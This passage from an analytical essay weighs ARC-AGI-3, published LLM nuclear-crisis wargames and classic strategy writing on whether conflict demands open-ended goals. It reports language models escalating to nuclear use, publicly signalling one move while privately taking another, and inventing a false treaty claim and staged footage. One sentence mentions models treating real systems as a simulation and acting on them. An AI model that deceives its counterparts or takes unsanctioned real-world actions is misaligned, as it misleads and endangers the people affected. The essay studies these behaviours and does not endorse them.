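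There are reasons to be careful about how far the result generalises. *Explore Before You Solve* classified the 25 public games and concluded that simple strategies without intelligent exploration could complete all of them. This criticism doesn't directly apply to the September scores, which came from a different set of 55 games that the organisers do not release for general use. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with undisclosed rules, separates discovering rules from playing well under them. When the researchers supplied the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro could beat every game but one. They also rebuilt the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. People no longer had an advantage in the number of steps in these versions, which suggests that some of the early human lead came from seeing the grid more easily. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a cognitive scientist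 and long-standing critic of the field, called the system impressive but thought the main question was how robust its new ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

A model can also misidentify the game it is in. In 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which models whose instructions described a simulated exercise acted on real systems.

The rules in ARC-AGI-3 are unknown to the player but not contestable. Its designers fixed them beforehand and tested that people could discover them, and the rules do not change during play. The older systems struggled mainly when somebody chose the situation to make them lose, as the Dota 2 audience did with its line-up and KataGo's attackers did with their rings of stones. A model that learns rules quickly might recover from such an attack within the game, or an opponent might learn how the model explores and set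 traps for it. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show which would happen because its games have no opponent, unlike the simulated crises in which researchers have set language models against one another.

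## How do language models behave in open-ended crises?

Most published crisis simulations with language models involve nuclear weapons, and they attracted attention because the models escalated so readily. Three details of each experiment are more useful than the escalation for judging whether conflict requires a goal-directed agent: whether the models picked moves from a menu or wrote their own, whether they came up with moves the designers had not listed, and who supplied the goal.

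### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight imaginary nations, loosely based on real ones, and had a single language model play all eight. Each simulation covered 14 days. Each day, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with violent escalation scored at 28.

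All five models in the study escalated at the start, even when the simulation began without an attack, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up roughly 0.2 per cent of its actions in that peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

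Even the peaceful scenario contained a source of conflict, because Rivera and colleagues gave each nation a short history and a set of aims. Some nations wanted to overturn the international order, while others wanted to preserve it. The researchers acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied how the models behaved without conflicting goals.

The other experiment, by Max Lamparth and others, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Teams chose from a list of responses, none of them nuclear, and the scenario included orders from the president. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in the framing of the scenario.

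### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a tournament he ran in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models' developers have since released newer generations, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

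The models chose from a menu of 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Payne scored each option from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (strategic nuclear war), but the models did not see the scores. The first nuclear threats come at 125, the first use of a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon at 450, and a threat to destroy cities at 850.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it issued a public signal of its intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could check the other's signal against its action until the turn was over. The software showed each model what the opponent had signalled and done in the last five turns, and continued to show dramatic betrayals for longer.

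The models soon learned to exploit differences between what they announced and what they did. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. Gemini did what it had announced in only half of all turns.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and at least one threatened to destroy cities in 76 per cent. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower option that the simulation's random accidents raised to that level. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions.

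The scoring gave the models good reason to behave this way. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the options, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Models therefore usually lost territory by conceding and gained it by escalating. A threat against cities also counted as a much lesser threat until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the first use made later threats more valuable. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. The models couldn't see the formulas, but they could see who gained territory after each exchange, so their refusal to concede may have been partly a sensible response to the game.

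### What a deadline changed

Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, so the models knew of no limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
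| Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median of the highest level it reached | 175 | 900 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 could often tell that it was losing but kept choosing restraint, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it was restrained at first and then escalated sharply near the end. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, when it was losing to Claude, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces because it had not carried out its earlier threats. GPT-5.2 launched several tactical nuclear strikes just afterward.

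Payne suggests that training with human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence but not a prohibition. No one outside OpenAI can confirm this. Whatever the cause, the result matters because a time limit is one way to bound a task. GPT-5.2 had no goal beyond the end of the game in either condition, and it was more dangerous when the end was close and certain. Players who know which turn is last no longer fear what the opponent will do next, a familiar problem in deterrence theory. People who would rather give an AI system short tasks than lasting goals therefore can't assume that a short task will make it cautious.

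The deadline did not make every model play better. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. In one of the games it lost, Claude was close to total victory when it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming texts. One told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. Another said that defeat would mean the end of the nation's independence and that the models must consider "all options". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' content.

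Two details suggest that time did matter. First, in earlier rounds, when Payne did not enforce the deadlines, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when it was told that survival depended on striking first. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but Payne gives no figures for it. Second, an open-ended game between Claude and GPT-5.2 lasted until turn 40, the final turn allowed. On that turn, one player signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy cities.

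### Free moves in a border dispute and an Arctic crisis

Restricting a model to a menu of moves can make it look more violent than it is, because the menu may omit a compromise it would otherwise choose. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) let models write any move. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their game placed two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a long-disputed border.

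League and Dawson tried three set-ups. In the first, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, Red had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

League and Dawson suspect that the models escalate because of the goals a game sets, rather than any disposition of their own. They ran each set-up only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its free moves and its lack of assigned goals, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered. Their three set-ups narrow the question a little because all of them had free moves, so the format cannot explain why the third turned out differently from the second. The new objective is the most likely explanation,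 though the difference could be due to chance.

League and Dawson do not describe the off-ramps that their players found. The best evidence of invention by a model comes from a game described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026). George Mason University's National Security Institute ran the game in November 2025, with fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers playing against ChatGPT. The model played Russia, which had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. Its prompt gave it weighted priorities and a penalty for escalation, and it wrote one national decision in each of five turns.

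The model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform. When Norway tried to board, the model sent armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, circulated staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. No designer had listed these moves. The safety zone was also an attempt to change the rules by restricting where Norway could go. It had no real legal basis, but the attachés still had to debate how to answer it in public.

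It is hard to say how much of this was ingenuity. The model justified its zone by citing a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such thing. The model had adapted a real device, since the law of the sea allows safety zones around platforms, but only the coastal state, here Norway, can declare one. In the same game, the model offered Poland favourable terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy. In a wargame, a false claim like the one about the treaty can still affect the other side as a bluff would.

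Experts on Russia who reviewed the game thought the model too rational and too measured. It never made a nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation in the prompt. The same design choice that allowed free moves therefore also discouraged violent ones. The model invented moves, but it kept up its pressure in much the same way whatever NATO did.

### Answers to single questions

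*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The study came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, then varied the country that the model advised and added sentences to the text to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times.

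Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2 per cent of the time.

Nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of Payne's games, far above the benchmark's figure, partly because a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one. Payne's tournament contained about 650 actions. The paper counts 28 at or above the level of tactical nuclear use that were followed by another turn. This leaves out last-turn actions, but even if both sides had acted at that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70. Between 4 and 11 per cent of actions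 were therefore at that level, which is still well above the benchmark's figure but much closer to it.

The models' answers also varied between runs. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a planner who asked only once would not know which kind of answer the next run would give.

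For a sample of the questions, Jensen and colleagues added the option "None of the above" and let the models write their own recommendation. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 about other topics. Two experts then compared the 40 proposals with the original options. Most proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. All 14 proposals on arms control offered conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had excluded. Proposals that departed from the model's usual answer moved more often towards restraint or cooperation than towards force.

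These proposals are modest compared with a fabricated legal zone. But there is little reason for a surprising answer to a single question, because nobody will reply to it.

### Scenario wording and training text

Critics argue that results like these reflect the words that go into a model, including those in the prompt, rather than any judgement about strategy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises the only side that has nuclear weapons. The experiment fixes nine rounds of rising hostility in advance, so the model decides only the tenth. Only the language of the prompt varies, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

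Payne's prompts also described the leaders. Gemini, playing a leader described as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", said it used its bravado deliberately. In another scenario, the prompt included a line that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as an instruction to press its advantage. Payne points out that the models behaved very differently from one another with the same texts, and kept their distinctive styles whichever state they played. The wording therefore did not determine their conduct by itself, but it may still have had a considerable effect. GPT-5.2's behavior is the clearest sign that a change of scenario could matter a great deal.

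Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 in their benchmark. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers rose by 4.2 percentage points. If alarming words alone had caused its transformation in Payne's games, a larger increase might be expected. The comparison is rough, because the model in the benchmark answers a single question, with no earlier loss of territory and no approaching deadline.

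Other critics look for an explanation in the models' training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training text. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and said that it needed testing.

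Training text might explain why the models in Payne's tournament never conceded anything, but it cannot by itself explain why GPT-5.2 was passive in one scenario and ruthless in another, since its training was the same in both. This explanation also does not fit easily with the first two of League and Dawson's set-ups, in which models found ways out. Models may have learned several kinds of behaviour from their training text, and the situation may bring out one or another.

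League and Dawson found a more direct sign that training text influences how models behave. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history is badly suited to a conflict whose rules can change, because it follows the historical story even when the situation no longer fits. This would be a failure to adapt, which a lasting goal would not fix.

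### Where the goals came from

| Experiment | How the models moved | Moves that nobody had listed | Who supplied the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Menu of 27 actions, plus messages | Impossible, except in messages | The designers, in a description of each nation |
| The US–China wargame of 2024 | Listed responses | Impossible | The scenario, including presidential orders |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Menu of 30 actions, plus public statements | Impossible, except in statements | The scenario, with territory as the score |
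| League and Dawson | Free text | Possible, but not described | The players in two set-ups, the designers in the third |
| Wolfe | Free text | A legal zone, staged footage and others | The designers, as weighted priorities |
| Jensen and colleagues | Menu of two to five options | Combinations and conditions, when allowed | The scenario |

Only the free-text games are close to a conflict with contestable rules. The others have fixed rules, although their subject is open-ended. In Payne's tournament, for example, a model could threaten a city but could not bring in a third country, propose a different prize or reject the scoring system.

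In nearly every experiment, people wrote the goal into the prompt. Such experiments can show how a system pursues a goal it was given, but not that it needs a goal of its own. If anything, they show that a few sentences from a principal are enough to make a model pursue an aim for the length of a crisis. Persistence also came from outside the models. In Payne's games, the software gave the models a record of past turns, and nothing carried over when the game ended.

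The players who chose their own agendas in League and Dawson's first two set-ups came closest to having goals of their own, and they were calmer than the other players. This counts against the expectation that self-chosen goals are more dangerous, but a few runs cannot settle the question, and an agenda that lasts for one game is very different from an open-ended goal.

Wolfe's report contains the best support for the claim that some lasting aim is necessary. The reviewers found that the model's actions were consistent from turn to turn but did not clearly build towards any outcome. For example, it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed to serve no Russian purpose. Wolfe recommends that future games give the model a clear strategic objective from the start, and says either the person running the game or the model itself could write it.

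League and Dawson propose a study of a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario. It would compare menus with free moves, and assigned goals with self-chosen ones. The study could show what causes escalation, but testing whether contestable rules require a goal-directed agent would take a different comparison, in which an opponent changes the rules during the crisis. One system would keep a standing goal throughout, and another would wait for a person to write new instructions after each change. The difference in results would measure how much the standing goal helped, including the time it saved.

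## Does conflict without limits on means require goals without limits?

Much of the appeal of a standing goal comes from the assumption that a side must have unlimited aims to survive an enemy who will use any means. Strategists have argued over versions of this assumption for two centuries. Many recommend some kind of persistence, but they mean different things by it.

Some people use "open-ended goal" to mean continuous activity. A hospital's emergency department never closes, although each patient's treatment ends and the department doesn't try to run the rest of the hospital. Others mean a lasting but limited aim, such as Swiss neutrality, which has continued through two centuries of changing governments and requires no action on most days. An aim can also keep growing, so that each success becomes the starting point for a larger demand. This kind of aim has neither an end nor a limit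 on scope, and it comes closest to the open-ended goal in step four of the argument for goal-directed agents.

### Unlimited measures, limited objectives

Qiao and Wang (1999) were senior colonels in the Chinese armed forces when they wrote *Unrestricted Warfare*, published in Beijing that February. They wanted to know how a weaker country could make up for the technology that the United States had displayed in the Gulf War. They described the Asian financial crisis of 1997 as an attack by the investor George Soros and thought it as destructive as a war. War had once meant using armed force to make an enemy submit. They redefined it as using any means, armed or unarmed, lethal or not, to make the enemy accept one's interests.

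The means include currency speculation, hacking, news coverage and what they call international law warfare, which consists of being the first to write the regulations. They wanted commanders to combine these. In one of their scenarios, an attacker secretly gathers capital and sets off a financial crisis in the enemy's country. Viruses already planted there and a network attack then shut down its electricity, transport, telephones and media, causing panic and riots. The army moves in last, and the enemy signs a humiliating treaty. RSIS (2002), a school of international studies in Singapore, sorts the combinations into four kinds: across nations and organisations, across domains such as finance and war, across types of means, and across levels, as when one truck bomb achieves a strategic result.

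Near the end of the book, the colonels set out eight principles. Six are roughly what a reader would expect from the title: consider every factor, act in several places at the same time, attack where the enemy isn't looking, coordinate military with non-military forces, waste nothing, and keep adjusting until the war is over. The other two, "limited objectives" and "unlimited measures", are meant as a pair. The colonels write, in the American government's translation, "Do not pursue objectives which are unrestricted in time and space." They say an objective must always be smaller than the measures available for it, and they give General MacArthur in Korea, the Americans in Vietnam and the Soviets in Afghanistan as examples of what happens otherwise.

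They use "unlimited measures" to mean that a commander may choose from every kind of measure to reach a fixed objective, but need not use all of them or the most extreme. Nuclear weapons are their example of a measure detached from any objective. They argue that weapons that could annihilate mankind cannot serve a purpose, and that people therefore set them aside.

Many readers have nevertheless taken the book as a call for total war. An American edition carried a subtitle about China's master plan to destroy America. Qiao encouraged this reading when he told a newspaper that in unrestricted warfare "there are no rules, with nothing forbidden", and the official translators quoted the remark on their first page. Read with the book's chapter on principles, the remark is about the choice of means. *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010), an essay in *Small Wars Journal*, places the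 concept closer to the grand strategy of the British writer Basil Liddell Hart than to the total war of the German general Erich Ludendorff. Grand strategy in Liddell Hart's sense uses a state's economic and diplomatic power as well as its army, while Ludendorff's total war mobilises the whole of society.

The correction can go too far, though, because the colonels define "limited" only by comparison with the means. In a footnote, they explain that an objective is limited if it doesn't exceed the available measures, whatever a leader's own sense of restraint. A sufficiently powerful state could therefore pursue something enormous and still satisfy the principle. One of their success stories is General Sherman's march through Georgia in 1864, when Union troops burned and plundered their way to Savannah. The North was fighting to abolish the Confederate government, which few people would call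 a limited aim. The colonels also write that a side which has achieved one objective will have the strength to pursue the next, and their principle doesn't limit how many objectives there may be or what they may add up to.

Their example of failure is also open to question. In 1973 Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal, broke through the Israeli line and then stopped for five days, which gave Israel time to recover. The colonels conclude that Egypt failed to achieve a limited objective because it limited its measures. But President Sadat wanted above all to break a diplomatic deadlock, and Egypt got Sinai back under the 1979 peace treaty, so its limited measures arguably served his limited objective quite well.

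The colonels also recognised that a larger ambition can help. Forward Observer's *Unrestricted Warfare* (2023), a summary for a commercial audience, quotes their warning that a state fighting a limited war will often struggle to gain an advantage over a small group fighting an unlimited one. This only weakly supports the view that unlimited means require unlimited goals, because such groups also hide among civilians and ignore laws that bind an army. Their success may come more from these methods than from their ambitions.

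The colonels thought it absurd to tie a war to a predetermined plan. They wanted commanders to gather information and revise their actions from beginning to end, relying more on intuition than on mathematical deduction. In their account, a war might end quickly, since one modern battle can decide it. They were theorists, and the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, in its summary, called their work "a very abstract book" without concrete prescriptions. The book shows that two people who thought hard about war without limits on means saw no need for unlimited goals, but it doesn't show that their advice would win.

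### Clausewitz and the pull towards extremes

A better argument for the assumption comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published posthumously in 1832. Clausewitz first considered war in pure theory, as a duel on a large scale. If one side uses force without scruple and the other holds back, the first gains the upper hand, so each drives the other to use more. Each must also try to disarm the other completely, because an enemy that still has an army may disarm it instead. Finally, each must raise its effort to overcome the other's strength and will, which gives the other a reason to do the same.

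The claim that each side must disarm its enemy concerns aims as well as means. If it held in practice, the rivalry that removes limits on force would also remove limits on each side's aims, and no state could safely settle for less than total victory.

Clausewitz did not think the argument for unlimited escalation held in practice. Real enemies know a good deal about each other before they fight, so each can respond to what the other is likely to do rather than the worst it could do. They also cannot use all their strength at once. Territory, population and allies come into play slowly, and a side that expects another chance keeps something in reserve. The result is not usually final, because a defeated state often sees its defeat as a temporary evil that later politics may put right, so neither side must stake everything now.

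Clausewitz thought that once war no longer tends to extremes, the value of its political object should determine how much a government sacrifices and for how long. When the sacrifice exceeds that value, the government must give up the object and make peace. This is a stopping rule, though applying it takes judgement. The object can also change, even radically, as the war shows what is possible, but that change is a matter for policy, and the army remains its instrument. In a note of 1827, Clausewitz planned to revise the whole book around the difference between wars to overthrow an enemy and wars to take some land on the frontier. Both kinds are war, and the same army might fight either.

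So Clausewitz does require a government to keep paying attention to what the war is worth, and governments often fail to do so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Wars End*, Gideon Rose describes a habit among Americans of treating war as combat and little else. When a Marine general who had helped to capture Baghdad in 2003 was asked whether planning for the peace inevitably suffers, he replied, "You know, you shoot the wolf closer to the sled," meaning that the most immediate threat comes first.

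### Wars that end and wars that do not

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later served in Ronald Reagan's Defense Department, wrote a short book about this failure, *Every War Must End* (1971). He wrote that war plans are often "plans without an ending", in which leaders work out the battles and leave the conclusion to hope. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is the classic case. Its planners hoped that a great change in American opinion would somehow end the war. The prime minister, Tojo Hideki, compared the decision to jumping with closed eyes from the veranda of a cliffside temple in Kyoto.

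Japan had ambition and determination but no plan for turning its early victories into a peace that the United States would accept, and stronger commitment would not have supplied one. *There is No New Thing Under the Sun*, Bryen's (2019) review of Iklé's book, summarizes the book's advice as setting achievable military and political aims and stopping when they have been met.

In the preface to a later edition, Iklé turned this into warnings for American leaders. They should not commit forces without a clear military strategy, merely to demonstrate resolve, or to punish an enemy by bombing targets that have no bearing on its military defeat. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, applied these warnings in *Every War Must End* (2013), an Arms Control Wonk post named after the book. He thought that the first President Bush had followed Iklé's advice in the Gulf War of 1991, and that the second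 had gone against all of it with the War on Terror, which had no end and no geographical boundary. President Obama then narrowed the aim to defeating al-Qaeda's core leadership, which Krepon considered achievable, before widening it again to the group's "affiliates" and "associates".

Al-Qaeda comes close to the adversary assumed in the argument for open-ended goals. It ignored the rules that states observe and turned airliners into weapons. Krepon argues that an unlimited aim was the wrong response because it left American leaders with no way to tell whether they were winning and no basis for deciding which new groups or countries to leave out.

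A limited aim does not guarantee that a war will end, because the enemy also has to agree to stop. IRSEM's *How do wars end* (2026), a study from the French defence ministry's research institute, notes that Donald Trump claimed more than fifty times that he could end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours. American mediation in the spring of 2025 mainly showed how irreconcilable the two sides were.

Even the Gulf War, Krepon's model, did not end the conflict with Iraq. The coalition achieved its aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, but American aircraft then patrolled Iraqi skies for twelve years, until the United States invaded in 2003. A planner who considered only the war would not have prepared for most of what followed.

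### Strategy without a final victory

Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, uses this kind of case to build the strongest argument for an aim that has no end point. In *Pure Strategy* (2005), he tells strategists to discard the notion of victory. Battles and wars end, and people can measure whether they won them, but dealings between states go on afterwards. For Dolman, strategy is therefore "a plan for attaining continuing advantage", and the strategist tries to keep events moving on favourable terms instead of bringing them to a conclusion.

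Dolman offers Stalin as a model. By the end of 1943 Germany's defeat was no longer much in doubt, and Dolman says Stalin shifted his focus from military victory to arranging the peace. He pushed to occupy Berlin quickly, brought eastern Europe under Soviet control, and gained territory in Asia by negotiation.

Dolman's distinction between strategy and tactics also applies to contestable rules. Tacticians accept boundaries such as time, terrain, weather, technology and law, while strategists try to change them. A player who wants to shape the next contest as well as win the present one has a reason to work on the rules, but one whose task ends with the battle does not.

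This is the best support for step four in the strategic literature, but it is only partial. Dolman says that strategy has no point of completion, but an aim can be endless and still narrow in scope, as the Swiss example shows. "Advantage" could mean a secure border or a dominant position in the world. Dolman sometimes writes of enhancing the state's position, which suggests growth, though he doesn't say that the enhancement must continue forever.

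A goal that nothing can complete also has a practical weakness. Dolman remarks that it may take centuries to determine who truly won the Second World War. Stalin's gains in eastern Europe lasted until 1989, so a reader may judge the model strategist differently depending on the date. Nobody can correct a strategy now based on results that won't be known for centuries. An agent with this goal would have to use some shorter-term measure of success, and a government that wrote that measure down would have given the agent a bounded task.

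Dolman's tactician resembles an AI service. A tactical task needs an end condition, criteria for meeting it and a time limit, because other actions depend on it. The strategist uses the result, win or lose, to plan what comes next. *Pure Strategy* describes an unending aim, but it divides the work so that most of the people fighting do not hold that aim. Dolman also doubts that individual decisions matter as much in strategy as in tactics, since structures and the combined choices of many people have more effect. This makes it harder to argue from his account that a single agent must hold the aim.

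### Security that a pause can lose

Computer networks provide a more concrete reason never to stop. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states were wrong to treat cyber conflict like nuclear conflict. Fischerkeller's slides *Cyber Persistence and National Security* (2023) contrast three kinds of security. Nuclear security depends on the adversary believing that an attack would bring ruin. Conventional security depends on whether attack or defence currently has the advantage. Security in cyberspace depends on *initiative persistence*, a continuous effort to find and use vulnerabilities before the other side does.

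The argument begins with the premise that networks connect everyone, so rivals are in constant contact. Software changes all the time and always contains flaws, so an attacker who loses one way in can look for another. According to slides published by NSI (2023), a defender therefore defends "only in the moment". Stopping an intrusion does little to reduce the adversary's capacity for the next one, whereas sinking a submarine leaves the adversary with one fewer.

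Attackers keep each theft or disruption below the level that would provoke an armed response. A typical operation is a *fait accompli*, a gain that one side takes, leaving the other to accept it or go to greater trouble to reverse it. No single gain is worth a war, but the gains add up, so a side that waits to be attacked or pauses after a success loses ground.

The theory underlies American military doctrine. US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement" in 2018. In *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (2019), General Paul Nakasone, its commander at the time, wrote that the command had been a "response force" and that "we cannot operate episodically". The old force had prepared ways into particular targets and held them ready for a crisis. But computers and data change with ordinary use, so a way in that nobody maintains may stop working before anyone needs it. The new force would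 operate all the time and outside American networks, as warships patrol the seas instead of staying in port.

The evidence that pausing loses is ambiguous. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, point to the previous fifteen years, when American strategies gave priority to deterrence while hostile operations grew in frequency, scale and sophistication. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that far more of American life moved onto networks in those years, so there was more to attack. Cyber Command changed its doctrine in 2018, but the record after that is no clearer. In late 2020, more than two years after the change, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had spent months inside American government agencies, using software from a company called SolarWinds. Fischerkeller and Harknett would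 answer that the rest of the government had not changed, and in 2021 they were still urging it to.

Critics accepted much of the diagnosis. A 2018 response in The Cipher Brief agreed that cyber forces were already in persistent engagement with one another but objected that the command had ignored the risks, including those of operating in the networks of other, possibly friendly, countries. The Lowy Institute's *Binary error*, a review of the 2022 book, adds that this constant competition rarely involves direct engagement between states. Cyberspace has vulnerable parts but is resilient as a whole, so the contest can continue for years without either side bringing the system down.

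Cyber persistence theory thus nearly reverses *Unrestricted Warfare*, which removes limits on means but limits objectives. The theory sets no limit on duration, but it restricts the means to campaigns whose effects are "short of threats and uses of force" and reserves deterrence for armed conflict. Neither combines unlimited means with unlimited aims.

The theory most clearly requires continuous activity in the service of a lasting aim, which is security. The aim does not have to come from the activity itself. Nakasone wrote that persistence is not "engagement for engagement's sake" but a better way to reach "objectives set by national leaders". The command's operators change with every shift, and its goals come from outside it.

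### When an aim has to grow

Some lasting aims do grow. Suppose two rivals have capabilities *a* and *b*, and each wants at least 10 per cent more than the other. The first needs *a* ≥ 1.1*b* and the second needs *b* ≥ 1.1*a*, so *a* ≥ 1.21*a*, which is impossible for any positive *a*. Whatever either side builds, at least one is dissatisfied and has a reason to build more. If each wants only at least 80 per cent of what the other has, both can be satisfied indefinitely at any ratio *a*/*b* from 0.8 to 1.25.

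Both pairs of aims last indefinitely, and the calculation does not involve means. The race comes from wanting to be ahead. Dolman's continuing advantage would start a race if each side understood it as a lead over the other, but not if each understood it as a favourable position that leaves room for the other's.

Safety may sometimes require a lead over rivals. If whoever strikes first can disarm an equal opponent, equality is dangerous, and Clausewitz's theoretical case of enemies who are each compelled to overthrow the other becomes realistic. Cyber persistence theory is closer to this condition than its language of security suggests, because under it, the side that acts first sets the terms. Cyber Command called its 2018 vision *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, and two rivals cannot both have superiority. The theory therefore gives some support for expanding goals, but only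 in cyberspace and only as far as the advantage of moving first extends.

An aim can also grow step by step. The side the colonels describe completes one limited objective and moves to the next. The hackers Nakasone describes carry out actions that are "individually inconsequential" but together shift the balance of power. Limiting each step does not limit what the steps add up to, and an opponent who sees only the individual steps may not learn the overall aim until late.

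Expanding goals during a war has drawbacks that its advocates tend to leave out. In Korea, the United Nations force first fought only to push the northern army back over the 38th parallel. When it succeeded, its aim became to unify the whole country, but China then entered the war, which ended close to the line where it had started. After the early success, the force's aim had grown faster than its means, the mistake that the colonels blamed on MacArthur.

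An aim that lasts beyond one conflict can give a reason to lose that conflict, even if the aim never grows. Dolman points out that when further conflicts are likely, a defeat now may be the best result available, as when a hustler loses the first few games on purpose. A player who cared only about the current game would not do this. The hustler plans across several games and plays each differently because of the others, but his aim is definite, and he can stop once he has the money.

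## Does deterrence need a player that cares about the next round?

Like the hustler, a firm or a state can lose on purpose now to gain later. It may fight one challenger, even if it loses more than the prize is worth, so that the next one stays away. Deterrence, which means discouraging an action by threatening a damaging response, often depends on this, because carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it. Once the challenger has acted, that side has a reason to fight only if it cares about what happens afterwards, and an AI service with one bounded task does not. Deterrence is therefore the best formal argument for step four, and game theorists have modeled it numerically.

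### Twenty towns

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain with a shop in each of twenty towns. In each town, a challenger decides whether to open a competing shop. The challengers decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a challenger enters, the chain (the incumbent) either yields and shares the market or fights a ruinous price war.

| | Incumbent gets | Challenger gets |
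|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays out | 5 | 1 |
| It enters and the incumbent yields | 2 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

If the players reason backward from the last town, every challenger enters, the incumbent never fights, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40, compared with 20 × 5 = 100 if every challenger stayed out. When the last challenger enters, the incumbent gets 2 by yielding and 0 by fighting, and it has no later challengers to deter, so it yields. The challenger knows this and enters. In the nineteenth town, the only reason to fight would be to deter the twentieth challenger, who will enter anyway, so the incumbent yields there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

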